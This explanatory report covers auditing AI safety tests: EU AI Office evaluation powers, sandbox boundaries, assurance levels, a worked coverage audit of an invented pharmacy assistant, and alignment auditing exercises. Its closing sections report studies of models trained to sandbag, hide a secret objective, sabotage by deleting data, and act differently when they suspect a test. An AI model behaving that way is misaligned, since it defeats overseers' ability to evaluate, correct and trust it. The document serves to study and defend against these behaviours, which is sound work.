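The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the Commission's access. Otherwise the company could learn which tests the assessors were running and prepare future models for them. But without the company's logs, there may be no independent record of the configuration tested, so the assessors need to keep their own record of each run, including the model version, instructions and safeguards.

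These powers are broad enough to check coverage thoroughly, but the regulation's rules on evaluations govern access and the choice of experts. They do not require the Commission to test every model or to list the configurations an evaluation left out. The Commission sets the objective of each evaluation, and the access it requests must be appropriate to that objective. For example, an evaluation of whether a model can help with cyberattacks might properly ignore how it behaves in a shopping assistant.

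In late August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about the duties that apply only to them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

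Such questions can establish which tests a company says it ran. To find out whether the list is complete, the AI Office would have to compare it with the deployed systems, which takes skilled staff. When the code was published, the experts who had led its drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the team implementing the whole Act to 200. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will also support the office's enforcement work.

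### Inspecting the test environment

An assessor also has to inspect the environment where a test runs. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers where the agent's mistakes should not affect anyone else. Several sandboxes did not work as intended in 2026. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) lists misconfigured network boundaries among the faults that recent evaluation incidents revealed.

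A faulty boundary can harm outsiders, and it also changes what the test measured. Suppose the testers believe an agent has no internet connection, but it has one. The agent might look up an answer it was supposed to work out, which would make it appear more capable than it is. It might also appear less capable, if it spends its time on outside systems and fails the set task. In both cases the test record would describe a configuration that did not exist. The railway testers at Waterloo had a similar problem when their test desk altered the signalling it was supposed to help them check.

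The EU code suggests that companies document each test environment and how it differs from the real world, to show that the results apply outside the test. Like a wiring diagram, this document can be wrong. An assessor who reads "no internet access" should ask somebody to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the test starts, and should look for unexpected connections in the network records afterwards. Both checks have to happen again whenever someone changes the environment, which means every test if engineers rebuild the sandbox each time.

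The Commission is building its own secure test environments to examine advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would make it less dependent on the developers' sandboxes but would need the same checks. They could also introduce a new difference between the tested and deployed systems, for example if the Commission's copy of an agent lacked a tool that customers have.

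### Grading an audit

Two assessors may both call their work an audit even if one read the company's documents and the other had months of access to its staff and computers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear:

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company; the best of current practice | starting point for all developers of advanced AI |
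| AAL-2 | risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | a still wider range of systems and decisions, with fewer assumptions | needs research and trials first |
| AAL-4 | enough to rule out significant deception by the company | needs research and trials first |

The levels resemble the safety integrity levels for chemical plant shutdown loops, but those correspond to numerical probabilities of failure. An AAL indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how much of the system the tests exercised. An auditor could establish beyond doubt that a company ran its tests honestly even if those tests omitted half the configurations.

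In their proposal, Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and treats the result as if it applied to the whole. They want auditors to consider internal as well as public uses of AI, and to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. An auditor with that freedom could draw up an inventory and look for gaps.

They also accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area, as long as the audits together cover a company's digital systems, hardware and management. This is practical because few audit firms are expert in everything. But one firm might audit the model and another the cloud platform without either checking the connection between them, which is a boundary problem like the one at Fermi 2. Someone would have to compare the scopes of the audits to notice the gap.

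Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. An audit of an AI system can go out of date within days or weeks. A company could link each finding to the tested version of every part, so that replacing a filter would mark the finding as expired until an auditor had reviewed the change. This would keep people from applying the finding to a different configuration, though it would not make the original audit more complete.

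### Secrecy, security, cost and independence

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything an assessor needs. A full description of a filter could help people evade it, and training methods are trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. They suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. The auditors would publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

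They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. This could help with large volumes of test records, but a summary can omit an entry that the auditor does not know to ask for. For a coverage check, it would be safer to give the auditor the complete list of configurations and tests and withhold the contents of the most sensitive ones. The auditor could then still see any empty entries.

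Giving outsiders deep access also creates a security risk, because a thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards. Under the EU code, companies are to take this risk into account, and evaluators must have suitable security procedures. The risk is greatest when outsiders have access to the weights themselves. Many questions about coverage can be answered with much less, such as a list of deployed versions, the settings for each test and the saved results, all of which a company can supply without giving access to its weights.

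The time and expense are harder to judge. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If one team spent the code's 20 business days on each risk in turn, it would need 80 business days, or about 16 weeks. Teams can work on the risks at the same time, but a new version may arrive before they finish. The code reduces the work by letting companies reuse assessments that are still appropriate and letting smaller companies provide less detail. Comparing an inventory with existing test records should cost far less than running new tests, and would help the company decide which new tests are worth paying for.

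Independence may be the most difficult problem. An evaluator who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to avoid awkward findings. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Control over scope matters particularly for coverage, because a company can get an honest and favourable report by asking only about the parts it has already tested. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and new ways of paying auditors. They also want a body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from poor ones.

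Some contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though people who have done this work are also well placed to describe its obstacles.

The European Commission's rules deal with part of the problem by letting the Commission choose the experts. Before appointing one, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with AI developers, and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert they think lacks the required independence or qualifications. If the Commission reads these rules strictly, it could exclude many of the people who know the systems best, since they have often worked with the companies that build them. But a former contractor could end up assessing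 a system whose test plan they helped write if the rules are read too loosely.

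## A worked coverage audit of a deployed AI assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain hires an auditor to check the safety testing of its AI assistant, and gives the auditor full access to its records, test results and systems. The chain, the assistant and all the figures about them are invented. Customers ask the assistant about medicines, and when its tools are on it can also look up prescriptions and order refills. Four settings vary from one conversation to the next:

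| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | main, fallback |
| Hosting route | the chain's own servers, Cloud A, Cloud B |
| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi, Swahili |
| Tools | off, on |

A filter on incoming messages sends risky ones, such as questions about overdoses, to the fallback model, which has stricter instructions. A second filter checks every answer and blocks dangerous ones.

The settings make 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 configurations. The company's testers ran all 1,000 questions in its evaluation suite in one configuration: the main model, on the chain's own servers, in English, with tools off. They switched off the incoming filter so that every question would reach the main model. The suite detected no dangerous answers, so the company claims that the assistant does not give dangerous advice.

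### Counting pairs of settings

One configuration out of 48 is about 2 percent, but that figure makes the task look harder than it may be. Many faults need only one or two particular options, such as the fallback model answering in Hindi, and a single test can check several pairs of options at once. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define ways to count them. The assistant has 44 pairs:

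- model and hosting route: 2 × 3 = 6
- model and language: 2 × 4 = 8
- model and tools: 2 × 2 = 4
- hosting route and language: 3 × 4 = 12
- hosting route and tools: 3 × 2 = 6
- language and tools: 4 × 2 = 8

Each configuration contains one pair from each line, so the company's suite covered 6 of the 44 pairs, or 14 percent. Kuhn and colleagues also define a stricter measure, which counts a line only if the tests include every pair in it. By that measure, the suite covered none of the six lines. The two measures can differ widely for larger test sets too. In one of the NIST report's examples, four tests of four on-off settings score 79 percent on the first measure and 33 percent on the second, so an auditor has to state which measure a percentage uses.

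Covering all 44 pairs takes at least 12 configurations, because there are 12 pairs of hosting route and language and each configuration contains only one of them. Twelve are enough if the auditor chooses the model and tools carefully:

| Language | Own servers | Cloud A | Cloud B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | main, tools off | fallback, tools on | main, tools on |
| Spanish | main, tools on | fallback, tools off | main, tools off |
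| Hindi | fallback, tools off | main, tools on | fallback, tools on |
| Swahili | fallback, tools on | main, tools off | fallback, tools off |

The company has already tested the configuration in the top left corner, which leaves 11.

This shortcut usually works because most software failures seem to require only a few settings to coincide, according to data on past failures cited in the user guide for NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Tool* (2012). Test sets that weren't designed to cover pairs vary widely in how many they cover. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft covered about 94 percent of pairs, while a set of open-source tests for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, covered fewer than half.

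The tests can still miss faults that occur only when three settings are combined. The assistant has 76 possible combinations of three options, and the 12 configurations cover 48 of them. None of the 12 has the fallback model working in Spanish with tools on. If the assistant misread Spanish dates under those settings and ordered refills a month early, every test in the table could still pass. Covering all 76 combinations would take 24 configurations.

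It is unclear whether the NIST guide's rule of thumb holds for AI systems, since the failure data came from ordinary software. The scaffold experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives reason for doubt, because the effects depended on the model, the scaffold and the behaviour being measured. Gringras concludes that testing each scaffold configuration is a minimum requirement. A company with 48 configurations could perhaps test them all, at least with a shorter suite, but one with thousands could not.

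### Checking the list against the records

The auditor begins with the company's inventory, which lists only two hosting routes. That would make 32 configurations and 36 pairs. But the auditor then checks the conversation records, which list the servers used, and finds that some conversations ran on a third route, Cloud B. Operations staff had rented it for busy evenings without telling the safety team. This check is similar to the wire count that nobody did at Clapham before the accident.

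The records may also be incomplete, so the auditor compares them with invoices from the hosting companies. The comparison has to run in both directions, because if an option is on the list but never appears in the records, customers may not be using it, or the software that should record it may be broken.

Next, the auditor looks for a test of each item on the corrected list and each part of the company's claim. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) did something similar for real models. They extracted 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then looked for matching tests among 97 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. An outsider could test only 29 of the claims by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal parts of the system or evaluations that an outsider could not repeat.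 They found a relevant request for 17 of the 29 and none for the other 12, although the claims and the requests came from the same three broad subjects.

Matching claims with requests takes judgement. One claim was that Opus 4.8 avoids some questions in a bias test that it could have answered, but does not give stereotyped answers. Moshood and colleagues matched this claim with a request for racial slurs and treated a list of slurs as evidence against it. Someone at Anthropic could reasonably object that the claim was only about the bias test. Such objections are easier to settle if the auditor writes down the reason for each match.

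### Testing the filters separately

The company's suite saved only the final answers, so it cannot show whether the model declined a dangerous request or the answer filter blocked a dangerous reply. The auditor therefore tests each filter alone. To test the incoming filter, the auditor sends 200 dangerous messages and checks which model received each one. To test the answer filter, the auditor replaces the model with a simple program that returns 200 prepared dangerous answers. Finally, the auditor reconnects everything and sends the 200 dangerous messages again.

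| Test | Own servers | Cloud A | Cloud B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages sent to the fallback model | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Prepared dangerous answers blocked | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Whole system: messages that got no dangerous answer | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

Nobody had connected the answer filter on Cloud B, but the test of the whole system still passed because the models declined the requests themselves. Suppose the models give a dangerous answer to one in 500 dangerous messages. Without the filter, there is still about a 67 percent chance that 200 test messages all produce clean results. A filter that blocks 95 percent of dangerous answers would reduce the rate to one in 10,000, so customers on Cloud B would face twenty times the risk of everyone else.

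The whole-system test is still necessary because it is the only one in which the real parts work together. But it cannot confirm that the auditor switched both filters back on afterwards. To check this, the company can set the answer filter to block a harmless code word, and the auditor can ask the assistant to repeat that word on each hosting route.

### Ranking the gaps

The company cannot close every gap at once, so the auditor ranks them by their share of risky messages, which the auditor estimates by reading a random sample of conversations. Ranking by share of all use can mislead here, because the fallback model handles only 6 percent of all conversations but 90 percent of the risky ones, which the incoming filter sends to it. The tested configuration handles only 4 percent of the risky messages, so by the formula for the untested share of use, the clean result puts almost no limit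 on the overall failure rate.

The auditor multiplies each share by a severity score. A dangerous answer scores 5 because a customer may ignore it or ask a pharmacist, while a wrong order scores 10 because the assistant has already acted. These scores are rough, and a different auditor might choose others. The shares also overlap, since a message can be in Spanish and also go to Cloud A.

The last step is to check that the results were scored. The suite produced 1,000 answers, but the scoring program crashed on 150 of them, and the summary counted the missing scores as passes. Most of the 150 were long answers about overdoses.

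| Item | On the company's list? | Tested and judged? | Share of risky messages (%) × severity | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback model | yes | no | 90 × 5 = 450 | test first |
| Tools on | yes | no | 15 × 10 = 150 | test next |
| Cloud A | yes | no | 30 × 5 = 150 | test next |
| Spanish, Hindi and Swahili | yes | no | 20 × 5 = 100 | test after those |
| Cloud B | no | no | 8 × 5 = 40 | connect the answer filter now, then test |
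| Tested configuration | yes | 150 answers not judged | 4 × 5 = 20 | score the 150 answers |

Cloud B has a low weight but needs immediate attention because the auditor has found a fault there. The weights are useful only for deciding where to look next.

If the company spreads its 1,000 questions evenly over the 12 configurations, each gets about 83. A fault confined to one configuration would then have to affect about 3.5 percent of that configuration's answers for the test to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Catching smaller faults takes many more questions. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 clean results to cut the odds of a 1 percent failure rate, relative to a rate of half a percent, to a tenth of what they were before the test. Doing this for all 12 configurations would take about 5,500 questions, or about 55,000 if both rates were ten times lower.

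Scoring that many answers requires software, which can be badly wrong. Moshood and colleagues reworded their benchmark requests and used automatic classifiers to find cases where a model had refused the original but complied with the new version. The classifiers flagged 312 cases, but when people checked them, only 19 were real failures in which the new request kept the original's harmful purpose. Gringras found that replacing an AI judge with a program that looks for typical refusal wording would have changed four of five findings and reversed some. The auditor should have people check a sample of the answers that the software passed as well as those it flagged, because the failures it missed are the ones that leave customers at risk.

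### Planting faults

This work shows what the tests exercised, but not how well they catch faults. To measure how well they do, the auditor can plant faults deliberately, as in mutation testing. For the pharmacy assistant, a planted fault could be an answer filter that ignores Swahili, an out-of-date set of instructions on Cloud A, or a tool that orders refills without asking the customer. The auditor plants the faults in a copy of the system, so that none can remain in the deployed one, and does not tell the testers what the faults are.

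Suppose the auditor plants 20 faults and the improved suite catches 18. The estimated catch rate is 90 percent, but with so few faults the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. Catching 90 of 100 planted faults would narrow it to between 82 and 95 percent.

The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If the suite has found nine real faults and catches 90 percent of all faults, there were probably about ten to begin with. At the lower end of the interval for the catch rate, there could have been 13. This estimate works only if the real faults are about as easy to find as the planted ones, and people tend to plant faults they can imagine. If both missed faults appeared only when three settings were combined, the suite could be excellent at finding disconnected filters and poor at finding faults that depend on combinations of settings.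 The auditor should therefore report the results for each kind of fault as well as the total.

Frequent false alarms also make a clean result weaker evidence that a system is acceptable. Kaur gives the example of a test that finds harm in 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely for an acceptable system as for a dangerous one. If the test also found harm in 85 percent of acceptable systems, a clean result would be only 1.5 times as likely. To measure the false alarm rate, the auditor has to include some copies without a planted fault.

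### Auditing exercises with real models

AI researchers have planted faults in models. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored its answers, and to keep that objective secret. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

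People can attempt this puzzle only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave it to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The investigator solved the puzzle in 13 percent of attempts. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Another of their agents found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models, though a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it collected. Seven out of ten is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The researchers also warn that they had used the puzzle while developing the investigator, which may have inflated its results, and that planted behaviours may not resemble real ones.

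Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either sample conversations or documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which had another AI model write varied openings for the target model to complete, raised this to 58 percent.

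The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar effect in medical models with planted biases. The more readily a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditing agent found it by chatting, with a correlation of 0.79. An auditor can therefore raise the catch rate, without improving the tests, by planting faults in a way that makes them easy to find.

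One behaviour in the set of 56 resembles a fault that depends on a setting. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. It worked because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which in effect revealed a setting missing from the investigator's list.

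Two exercises that included innocent models had opposite results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by the UK's AI Security Institute. One team trained some models to hide their abilities during tests, which is called sandbagging, and gave innocent models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours of work, the auditing team had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagging model and accusing all three innocent ones. The team classified two correctly when it could also train the models.

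Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026) that an auditor at Anthropic had classified all five models correctly within two hours. Three of them sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. But nobody had trained these three to hide what they were doing or designed the other two to look guilty. The exercise shows that the company's audit can catch a fairly obvious fault, but gives little evidence about whether it can catch a concealed one.

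The automated part of that audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It scored most of the incriminating conversations correctly, but averaging their scores with thousands of others hid the problem. The human auditor found the incriminating conversations by reading those with the worst scores. The pharmacy's auditor should do the same, since one dangerous order in 1,000 conversations would barely change an average.

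### Where engineering methods fall short

The pharmacy's auditor can list the models, servers and filters, but not everything the main model might do. Nobody has a diagram of a model's behaviours as complete as the wiring diagram of a relay room. Tools that examine a model's internal activity sometimes help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, on a model biased against AI regulation, one such tool raised the investigator's success rate from one in 16 attempts to eight in 16. But on models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools did worse on average than ordinary chat.

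The inputs are also open-ended. A tester who has closed a relay contact and seen the current flow has little more to learn from that test, whereas the single inventory entry "Hindi" covers an unlimited number of possible messages, including ones that mix Hindi with English. Li and colleagues warn that coverage counts often overstate how deeply benchmarks test a risk. The two models that Moshood and colleagues tested refused more than 95 percent of the original benchmark requests, but rewording still produced the 19 confirmed failures. Random samples of real messages reduce this problem, though they will contain few examples of rare dangers.

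AI components also change more often than relays, but a good inventory limits the extra work. If the pharmacy replaces its fallback model, the auditor needs to rerun only six of the 12 configurations, which cover every pair that includes the new model. Adding a fourth hosting route would raise the minimum number of configurations from 12 to 16. Finding out about a change soon enough is harder, because the company and the hosting company might not announce it.

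Perhaps the most serious difference is that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Taylor and colleagues cite several studies in which advanced models did so. In one example, researchers at Anthropic had trained a model to sabotage. When somebody pressed it to release an AI model without permission, it reasoned that the request might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for later sabotage, and it refused. Because the model was trained to sabotage, the example shows that such reasoning is possible, not that it is common. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, all the tests together can reveal only that strategy.

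Taylor and colleagues think that basic monitoring would probably catch current models if they tried to hide their abilities. In their exercise, training on a single correct answer from the test was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. They also caution that hidden abilities may be easier to bring out in models trained to underperform than in models that have their own reasons to underperform. Treutlein and colleagues say they have yet to try saboteurs that can recognise a test. For the pharmacy, the most practical precaution is to keep scoring a sample of real conversations after release, when the model has no test to recognise.
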